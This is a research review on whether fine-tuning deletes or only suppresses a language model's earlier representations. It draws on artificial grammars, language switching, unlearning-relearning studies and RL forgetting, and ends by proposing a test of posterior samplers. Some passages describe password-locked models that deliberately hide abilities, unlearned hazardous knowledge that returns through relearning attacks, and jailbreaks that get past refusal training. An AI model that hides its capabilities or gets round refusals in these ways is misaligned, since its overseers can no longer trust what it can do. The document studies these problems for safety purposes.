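In this grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, every sequence starts as a single symbol. That symbol splits into an ordered pair of symbols, each of those splits into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the network's input tokens. Each level has 24 kinds of symbol, and each kind can split into any of six pairs with equal probability. The six pairs work like synonyms because they share a parent. Each pair has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the 16 tokens to the tree that produced them.

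Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million parameters for a million steps to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six ways of splitting each symbol and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing in the fine-tuning explicitly penalized the deleted rules.

To measure generation, the researchers had the network write sequences, worked out the tree behind each one, and calculated the share of splits that used a deleted rule. This share was one half before fine-tuning. To measure understanding, they gave the network sequences whose last token came from kept rules while the rest of the tree used deleted ones. The network can predict that token well only if it can interpret the deleted pairs. They also replaced a kept pair in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations with and without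 the swap. The activations barely differ if the network treats the pairs as synonyms.

The share of deleted rules in the network's own writing soon fell almost to zero at every level. The splits nearest the tokens changed first and the split at the root changed last, in times that roughly followed

t(ℓ) ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

where ℓ is the level, counted upwards from the tokens, and *k* is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With *k* = 3, level 4 takes 3 times as long as level 2. In pretraining, the time to learn a level grows much more steeply, as m^(ℓ+1) with *m* rules per symbol, so with six rules level 4 takes 36 times as long as level 2. Luo and colleagues think the difference arises because fine-tuning can reuse representations that pretraining had to build. They derive the first formula from the size of the first fine-tuning update, since a rule high in the tree has only a weak statistical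 link to any one token. The derivation is strictly justified only for the lowest level, although the measured times fit it at all four.

Throughout this stage, the network still predicted the last token almost as well as possible, and swapping in a deleted synonym hardly changed its activations. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more training. At that point, the representations of all the levels tested began to fade at about the same time, rather than in order from bottom to top.

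Luo and colleagues tested whether a network in the intermediate state would return to the deleted rules if a text already used them. They gave it the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which each split had an even chance of using a deleted rule, and let it write the rest. Nearly every split within the half it wrote used a kept rule. This result doesn't rule out that one line of the car dealer's dialogue could bring him back. The grammar picks each rule independently, so a deleted rule early in a sequence is no evidence that another will follow. But a character is consistent over a whole text, so one line from the car dealer is good evidence that he will speak the next.

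### Erasure through accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how the weights move. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by about the same amount at every step, roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in *t* steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the updates cancel, and the distance grows only as η√t. The time needed to move a distance *d* is therefore

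t = d/η under a steady push, and t = (d/η)² under random ones.

Tripling the learning rate should make a change happen 3 times as fast if a consistent gradient drives it, and 9 times as fast if random noise does. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The suppression of deleted rules sped up in proportion to the learning rate, and the loss of the representations sped up in proportion to its square. So a consistent gradient seems to drive the suppression, while accumulated noise wears away the representations. On average, the fine-tuning data had no tendency to remove or preserve them. The noise continues even after the network's behaviour has settled, because each batch of text differs a little from the average.

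The representations faded just as before when Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down a token once its probability was low enough. With this change, the share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, which suggests that the representations did not fade because the loss kept pushing those rules further down.

If drift is the cause, holding the weights near their pretrained values θ₀ should protect the representations. The researchers added a small pull at every step,

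θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

where λ sets its strength. A strong pull preserved the representations of the deleted rules for the whole run, and a weak one only delayed their loss. Suppression was just as fast with the pull as without it, because it needs only a small change in the weights. This pull acts on the weights themselves, whereas a KL penalty acts on the outputs, so one can't assume that the two have the same effect.

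Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls the weights towards zero instead:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Weight decay moves the network away from its pretrained weights over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.1. When this was shorter than the time the noise would have taken to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and the same visible behaviour can therefore preserve different amounts of the original model because of their weight decay settings, which developers often choose for other reasons.

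Luo and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned network on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the splits at each level. When retraining began after the suppression but before the representations had faded, the deleted rules at the upper three levels returned faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, with the greatest advantage at the root. When retraining began at the end of the longest fine-tuning run, only the rules at the root returned faster, and those at the other three levels took longer than in the randomly initialized network.

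Relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. The longer fine-tuning went on, the less probable the deleted rules became, and the more steps it took to relearn them. So a network can be slow to relearn a behaviour because it was strongly suppressed, even though the representations are intact. These relearning times come from a single run, so the exact figures could change, but if a fine-tuned sampler relearned the car dealer slowly, that wouldn't by itself show that he is gone.

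Deleting rules only narrows the training data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, so that the fine-tuning data contradicted the pretraining data. The network's predictions first got worse, falling to about what the unchanged levels below could support. It then learned the changed level, followed by each level above it. This took much longer than the initial adjustment, and longest when the change was near the bottom of the tree. The researchers don't claim that the old representations were completely lost, but the experiment suggests that fine-tuning disturbs a network more when it changes what things mean than when it only leaves things out.

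### French, Turkish and Python

The same researchers repeated the experiment with real text. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter network on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from the network's output well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

From about step 100, the network also began to lose its understanding of French. Its activations for a French sentence became similar to those for the same sentence with the middle words shuffled. French context became less useful for predicting an English sentence that followed. By the end of fine-tuning, relevant French context helped the network hardly more than it helped a model that had never seen French.

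Luo and colleagues took copies of the network at different points in fine-tuning and trained them on both languages again. A copy taken at step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but one taken at step 1,000 needed nearly as much training as a model that had learned only English. Pretraining had lasted 100,000 steps with batches of the same size, so fine-tuning for 1% of that length removed most of the advantage of the earlier French training.

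This is the best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always leave earlier abilities in place. The same pattern appeared when English was the missing language, when Turkish replaced French, and when the researchers turned off weight decay. But the networks were tiny by current standards, each fine-tuning experiment used a single run, and the step counts depend on the learning rate and network size. An English-only task can also do without French fairly easily. A deceptive character shares much more with the people a scientist model must still represent, so his representations might get more use during fine-tuning and last longer.

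There is less evidence for larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that followed a single formatting convention. In one test, every file used four spaces for indentation, although the model had learned several other styles. They report a similar separation of timescales only in limited cases. All their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

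### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Three years earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer, which they called a wrapper, on top of unchanged abilities. If the pretrained network computes a function *f*, the fine-tuned one computes g(f(x)), where *g* is a small, local change.

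In one experiment, researchers pretrained a small network to count how often a letter, nearly always *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could do the new task by counting the *a*'s and adding one. After fine-tuning, the network performed badly at counting *a*'s, as if it had lost the skill. But when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, it could count *a*'s again and got worse at the new task. Those few neurons seem to have contained most of what fine-tuning had added.

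This result depended on the training conditions. The learning rate was a hundredth of the one used in pretraining, and the data offered a shortcut that made the old skill useful. In a related experiment on a network whose weights the researchers had set by design, the attention pattern changed when they used a learning rate ten times higher and strings without the shortcut. So the wrapper account was not meant to describe all fine-tuning. According to the work on two timescales, even gentle fine-tuning can eventually erode the skills under the wrapper.

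In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan similarly described forgetting as a change in the task that a model infers from its prompt. On their account, a fine-tuned model too readily treats prompts as examples of its fine-tuning task, so it fails to use an ability it still has. Luo and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that a different prompt can bring such abilities back. The idea is close to the persona selection model, with tasks in place of characters. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things it has learned to refuse, are further evidence that training a model to refuse doesn't remove the underlying capability.

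### Resistance to alignment training

If fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, further training might easily undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have a general tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound, which makes it return quickly once changed.

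To test for resistance, one study fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. For each pair of copies, it then trained each one on the other's answers. Training the later copy on the earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes negligible, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721, and at most 0.2268 against 0.3229. The results are strikingly consistent, but the test doesn't isolate resistance very well, because the two directions use different texts and training loss depends partly on how predictable a text is.

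The rebound experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to write positive film reviews or to answer safely, then trained them in the opposite direction on 100 to 2,000 examples. The models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than the others'. Scores fell steeply at first, then more slowly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

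Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Their theorem concerns how much worse the model compresses each of two datasets when a third one disturbs it:

change in fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data is a thousand times as large as the alignment data, a small disturbance should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

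The theorem assumes a single model trained on all the datasets together, with data that follows a particular statistical distribution. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually doesn't revisit the pretraining data. The comparison with springs also suggests a force that pulls the model back, but Luo and colleagues found no such force in their networks. The weights drifted steadily further from their pretrained values until the researchers added a pull. After 1,000 steps on English, their bilingual network didn't return to French. Elasticity may describe short fine-tuning runs well, but a long run can apparently destroy the behaviour the model would have returned to.

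### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning methods aim to delete what a model has learned, whereas alignment training usually aims only to change behaviour, so unlearning is a harder test of whether earlier learning survives fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger took sets of facts that a model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided each set into five groups of 157. Knowing the facts in four groups should not help anyone guess those in the fifth. They made the model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth.

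They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, and another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations when it reads about the unwanted subject. The last trains the model on wrong answers. They scored the result by

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

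For facts from pretraining, every method that kept the model useful for other tasks had a recovery rate of at least 88%. For example, if the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, the unlearned model would score at least 70% after retraining, while guessing would give 25%. In one test, more aggressive unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep, and retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material.

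The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, little more than guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, though they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. A language model's characters come from pretraining, so the 88% figure probably applies better to them.

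Later work has mostly confirmed that relearning is easy. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a 6-billion-parameter model whose score on the unwanted material fell from 78.90 to 0.00 after unlearning and rose to 78.21 after relearning. Prompting alone was not enough to restore the score without updating the weights. *BLUR* (2025) found that models that had unlearned material about biological hazards regained some of it even when fine-tuned on harmless general text that did not contain the unwanted facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own unlearning method and another recent one also became less effective when the models were retrained on the forgotten material.

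Some newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model got 3 right after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. In another of the paper's relearning tests, however, a measure of recovered knowledge rose to 58%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to pairs of models that seemed to have forgotten the same amount, and the models trained with its new method consistently recovered less. Deeb and Roger's 88% therefore applies to particular methods, and better ones may remove more.

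Apparent resistance to relearning can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Among the versions whose changes were mostly limited to the unwanted material, the one made with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after relearning, and one made with a variant of RMU regained 30. Other versions recovered little, either because unlearning had changed almost nothing, which left little to restore, or because the model's behaviour had collapsed on other material too. Similarly, a posterior sampler that never relearned to write as the car dealer might have lost much of its ability to write as anybody.

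### Password-locked models

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer what a fine-tuned model still contains. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter model. They did the same for mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. Then they tried to restore the good performance without the password.

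For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on good answers in one part of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and for a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on one improved performance on the other. Recovery often spread this way even when each subject had its own password.

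Reinforcement learning, which had no good answers to imitate, was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance on code when the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes right. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward. If a posterior sampler never writes as the dealer, reinforcement learning might also fail to restore him, while training on a written example of his speech could work.

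These experiments show that a hidden ability can be restored with little training. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning leaves abilities intact, because the model was still trained to write good code whenever the password appeared. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't keep training an unused ability, and Luo and colleagues found that noise can then erase it. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that a password is a very simple condition, while abilities in real models may be hidden for more complicated reasons. They add that the hidden behaviour may be easier to bring out in their models because they had specifically trained those models to be good at the task.

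They also worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually superficial, so they trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions and locked some of them from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had learned the task before the lock, but still little data overall. Networks locked with more fine-tuning data were also harder to unlock.

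Luo and colleagues found the same pattern as in that last result, with networks taking longer to recover the deleted rules after longer fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues found the opposite, with scores falling faster and further in models trained on more alignment data. The different measurements may explain part of the conflict. Ji and colleagues measured the fall in scores, which can be larger when a model starts with a higher score, while the other two groups measured the training needed to restore a behaviour. But this can't explain why Ji and colleagues' best-trained models ended with the worst scores. Until somebody makes both measurements on the same models, it is unclear whether training a posterior sampler for longer would make an old character harder or easier to revive.

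### Relearning or new learning

One objection to this evidence is that quick relearning may just be fast new learning. Several of these studies help to answer this objection by including a control model that never had the ability.

Jain and colleagues pretrained small models to write children's stories with features such as a twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Twists appeared in 12% of stories from a control model whose pretraining data had none, and only one of the three fine-tuning methods brought the rate down to that level. They then trained all of the models to write twists. The table shows how often twists appeared, according to an automatic classifier.

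| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, so they must have retained something of that behaviour. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a test run only at the end would have missed the difference. The percentages for the other fine-tuning methods fluctuate, in one case from 88% to 50%, so the samples may have been small and the size of the lead is uncertain.

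In the hardest case of the letter-counting experiment, the fine-tuned network relearned to count *a*'s only modestly faster than a network that had learned only to count *b*'s. The fine-tuned network needed about 3,000 steps to count *a*'s perfectly again. The other network needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only with a higher learning rate.

The objection is weaker for facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, trained it on four groups of them and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on some of the facts therefore taught the model very little about the others, so the high recovery rates for facts from pretraining must come mostly from what was still in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues' results from training on a single example support the same conclusion, because one solved problem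 can't teach a model to program.

The objection is strongest for simple behaviours. In the artificial grammar, a randomly initialized network learned the lowest level of rules within very few steps, so fast relearning at that level would not have shown that anything was retained. At the higher levels, which link tokens far apart, networks that had kept their representations were far ahead of the randomly initialized one. The dealer's stock phrases may be like the lowest level, easy to teach to any model. But he also keeps track of what the customer knows and shapes every answer around the fault in the car. These habits depend on connections across a whole text, so their quick return would be better evidence that the character had survived.

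## Whether these findings carry over to posterior-sampling objectives

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a posterior sampler keeps its characters. A brief literature search found no study that probed, steered or retrained a GFlowNet-tuned language model to look for them. The search did not cover variationally tuned models, so relevant work may exist. The case for persistence rests on evidence from other methods, mostly supervised and preference training. Those methods change a model's outputs early and erode the underlying representations it has stopped using only much later, if at all. The inference is sound only if posterior training disturbs the model no more than those methods do.

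### How far the posterior is from the pretrained model

When the target is the pretrained model's own posterior, training doesn't have to move the model further than the task requires. Rearranging the identity behind the evidence lower bound gives, for any distribution *q* over explanations,

KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z | X)) = E_q[log p(Y | X, Z)] − log p(Y | X) + KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z | X, Y))

The first two terms on the right are the same for every distribution whose explanations have the same average log-likelihood as the posterior's. The last term is zero only for the posterior, so the posterior is the closest of these distributions to the pretrained model. A model trained on other people's explanations could do the task equally well and end up much further from the pretrained model.

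The closest distribution can still be quite far from the pretrained model's. Suppose that a tenth of the pretrained model's explanations give the observed answer a probability of 0.5, and the rest give it 0.0001. The posterior then puts 99.8% of its weight on the first kind. Its KL divergence from the prior is about 2.3, or 5.4 in the other direction. Both figures would be near zero if the model already expected the answer.

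The target also keeps some characters useful, since a sampler that has to explain one-sided texts still needs a representation of advocates. This protects only the characters who help to explain the training data, so a sampler trained on arithmetic has little use for a representation of a car dealer. The deleted rules in Luo and colleagues' grammar had no such continuing use.

Reinforcement learning is the best-studied method related to posterior sampling. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also aims at a target distribution. Evidence about forgetting under reinforcement learning is therefore more relevant to posterior samplers than evidence from supervised fine-tuning.

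### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO). The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and selected those with the best trade-offs between the new task and six benchmarks of older abilities, such as common sense and programming. With reinforcement learning, the older scores hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same level on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

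The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence of the trained model from the original, measured on prompts from the new task. Across the language models, a curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence, it explained 96%. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% in the classifier, and changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%.

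The classifier's new task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different distributions of answers gave perfect accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these was closest to the original network's answers and used it to generate labels for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the outputs moved rather than on the training algorithm, which favours the persistence of simulated characters in a sampler whose target is the posterior.

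To find out why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model, the paper compares four objectives on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own current answers kept it closer to the original than the two that used a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Penalizing wrong answers made little difference. The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always right. That policy is the starting model conditioned on being right, which is also a posterior. The proof requires a convex family of policies, which neural networks don't form. It also measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀). The opposite direction predicted forgetting best, but this one did almost as well in the classifier, at 93%.

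None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can write as a particular character. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that unused representations survive a long training run. When a modified loss stopped pushing the outputs of Luo and colleagues' networks further, the divergence on the training task probably stopped growing, but the representations still faded on the same schedule. Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain why a larger divergence causes forgetting, and the relation they found may hold only for runs too short for much drift.

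### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning also appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, counting preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. When the researchers repeated two runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models.

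The source of the training text had the largest effect on how many weights changed. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made little difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which is about a fortieth of the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. If the training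 program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, about 20 steps in the same direction will change the bfloat16 value.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that an update can be nearly dense in 32 bits while about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stay the same. The optimizer also affects sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found much sparser updates with plain gradient descent than with a version of Adam.

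Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they were within 10⁻⁵ of each other. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes this fixed tolerance because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers depends on their magnitude. With a test that accounts for this, 53.8% and 36.3% of the weights were unchanged in two models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8% in one trained on supervised examples. The methods do differ, but by less than the earlier figures suggest.

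Even a truly sparse update would not protect any particular character. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in the network and that the changes were almost full-rank, leaving no untouched region where a character could be stored. Small steps are a better reason to expect persistence. Under Luo and colleagues' scaling, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ makes suppression take about 33 times as many steps and the erosion of representations about 1,100 times as many. A model trained at the lower rate would therefore spend much longer with a character suppressed but intact. This estimate extrapolates from small networks under supervised training, and a run with larger steps would lose the advantage.

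### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or reweights them

If training of this kind only changes how often a model does things it could already do, the characters should survive it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models at one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

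A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on school mathematics problems. At least one chain of reasoning was sound for 24 of the 25 problems. They conclude that the training makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

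Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion but not the decline in pass@*k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 1/8 per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* = 256 attempts is already indistinguishable from 1. More training on that problem can't raise this score, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When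 Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

However, a base model that fails all 256 attempts may still be able to solve the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so some of the new successes may be rare solutions that became common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the stronger claim that reinforcement learning combines simple skills into reasoning that the base model didn't have. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

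Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from this kind of training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's worked solutions and trained probes to detect the mistakes from its activations. The model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance on the reasoning before it.

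We would expect this if training changed the output but not the representations. But the first checkpoint came after 200 steps, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. Arithmetic errors also matter throughout arithmetic training, which makes it less surprising that the model continues to represent them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a character that plays no part in the task.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, but neither side claims that it deletes the representations behind old ones. Solutions that no longer appear in 256 samples may only be suppressed. A posterior sampler should lose fewer of them, since it is trained to produce every explanation in proportion to its probability.

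### Penalties on outputs and penalties on weights

It is tempting to count the KL penalty as protection for the characters, since it holds the model close to the pretrained one. But it only holds the outputs close, and only on the prompts used in training. For small changes Δ in the weights,

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to each pair of weights. If a weight affects only fiction about car dealers and the training prompts contain none, its entries in *F* are zero. It can then drift any distance at no cost.

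Luo and colleagues tested a pull on the weights themselves, which corresponds to the penalty

½ λ Σᵢ Δᵢ²

Here every movement is penalized, whether or not it affects an output, which may be why a strong pull preserved the representations of the deleted rules. A KL penalty does not guarantee this, and the two experiments described above suggest that its effect is small. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without one, and Mukherjee and colleagues found almost as many unchanged weights without one as with it. Both attribute these results mainly to training on the model's own samples.

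A KL penalty might protect characters better if developers computed it on a broad range of ordinary text, including fiction, because *F* would then cover the weights that matter for that text. If developers train only a low-rank adapter, weight decay also acts as a weight penalty, because shrinking the correction BA brings the network back towards the pretrained model. Weight decay could therefore slow the loss of representations in a sampler built with adapters, even though it sped up that loss in Luo and colleagues' networks.

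### Reasons to expect less persistence

GFlowNet training often uses text that the current model would rarely write, such as stored samples and worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on text from elsewhere can take the model far from its starting point, because it trains the model to imitate that text. A GFlowNet loss instead raises the probability of a stored explanation only if that probability is too low relative to the reward, and lowers it if it is too high. With enough capacity and training, the stored text affects how the model learns but not the distribution it ends up with. Real runs stop early, however, and the arithmetic model that Hu and colleagues trained seems to have stayed closer to its stored worked solutions than the posterior required. This kind of training falls between the two types that Shenfeld and colleagues compared, and they didn't study it.

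Some GFlowNet targets, such as Hu and colleagues' uniform distribution over integers, also don't depend on the pretrained model, so nothing in the objective favours staying close to it. A target built from the model's own probabilities does favour staying close, though sharpening it with a low temperature weakens this effect.

The length of fine-tuning may matter more than either of these. A sampler that has to match the posterior over a wide range of questions could need far more updates than the few hundred in the published runs. After fine-tuning for only 1% as long as pretraining, Luo and colleagues' bilingual network had lost most of its advantage in relearning French. Scientist AI's developers could easily exceed that percentage if they fine-tuned a language model on a large contextualized dataset.

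A change of format could take the outputs further from the pretrained model's than any of the tasks above. Suppose a Predictor must answer every question with a single probability, and the pretrained model would reply in that form once in a million times. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) is at least log(10⁶), or about 13.8, whether or not the probabilities are accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues' relation would seem to predict heavy forgetting, but the divergence probably exaggerates how much the network has to change, because an example or two of the format in the prompt might remove most of it without changing any weights. If developers replace the output layer with one that gives only a number, the two models' outputs are no longer comparable and the relation doesn't apply.

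Such a network would no longer need the machinery that turns a character into prose. It would still need to represent who was speaking and what that person wanted, to estimate how reliable their statements were. So the ability to play the car dealer might fade well before the ability to recognize him. Contextualization could add to the disruption, since it changes what a plain assertion means. Luo and colleagues saw a larger and longer disruption when they replaced grammar rules than when they deleted them.

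### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could also compare the training methods by pretraining two small models, one on data that includes several thousand documents featuring an invented character, and a control on data without him. The character could be a lighthouse keeper who counts in dozens and lies about the weather. Both models would then go through the same fine-tuning.

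The fine-tuning task should have a posterior that researchers can calculate exactly. If explanations contain one to three words from a list of 20, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 candidates, which is few enough to score them all. Researchers could then compare models that are equally close to the posterior and equally good at held-out questions.

| Training | Text used | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
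| GFlowNet | The model's current samples | The posterior |
| GFlowNet with a replay buffer | Mostly stored samples | The posterior |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | The model's current samples | The posterior |
| Variational, with expectation-maximization | The model's current samples | A posterior that moves as the model is updated |
| Supervised, exact samples | Samples from the calculated posterior | The posterior |
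| Supervised, written explanations | Explanations by other authors | Those authors' distribution |

The variational run includes expectation-maximization because the evidence lower bound is otherwise the same as the KL-regularized objective at β = 1. Another run could train the model to output a single probability. All the runs should update every weight in 32-bit precision, since adapters would leave the original weights intact and rounding at lower precision could hide small changes. Researchers should save copies of the model after fine-tuning for 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the length of pretraining, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

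At each point they would give the model the keeper's first line and see whether it continued in his voice. They would also steer it with the pretrained model's vector for him and count the training steps needed to teach him again. The control model would go through the same tests. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) offers another measure. It isolates the parts of a network that support a persona by masking the other weights, without any training. If a mask found in the pretrained model still produced the keeper in the fine-tuned one, the weights that support him would still work together.

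Probes need more care, because retraining a probe can change its scores as much as fine-tuning the model does. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 14,400 statements with every combination of original or fine-tuned model and original or retrained probe, for each of 30 personas. Switching to the fine-tuned model lowered the average score by 0.320, and switching to the retrained probe lowered it by 0.395. A researcher who changed both at once might have attributed the whole difference to the model. Testing the same four combinations on a posterior sampler would separate the two effects.

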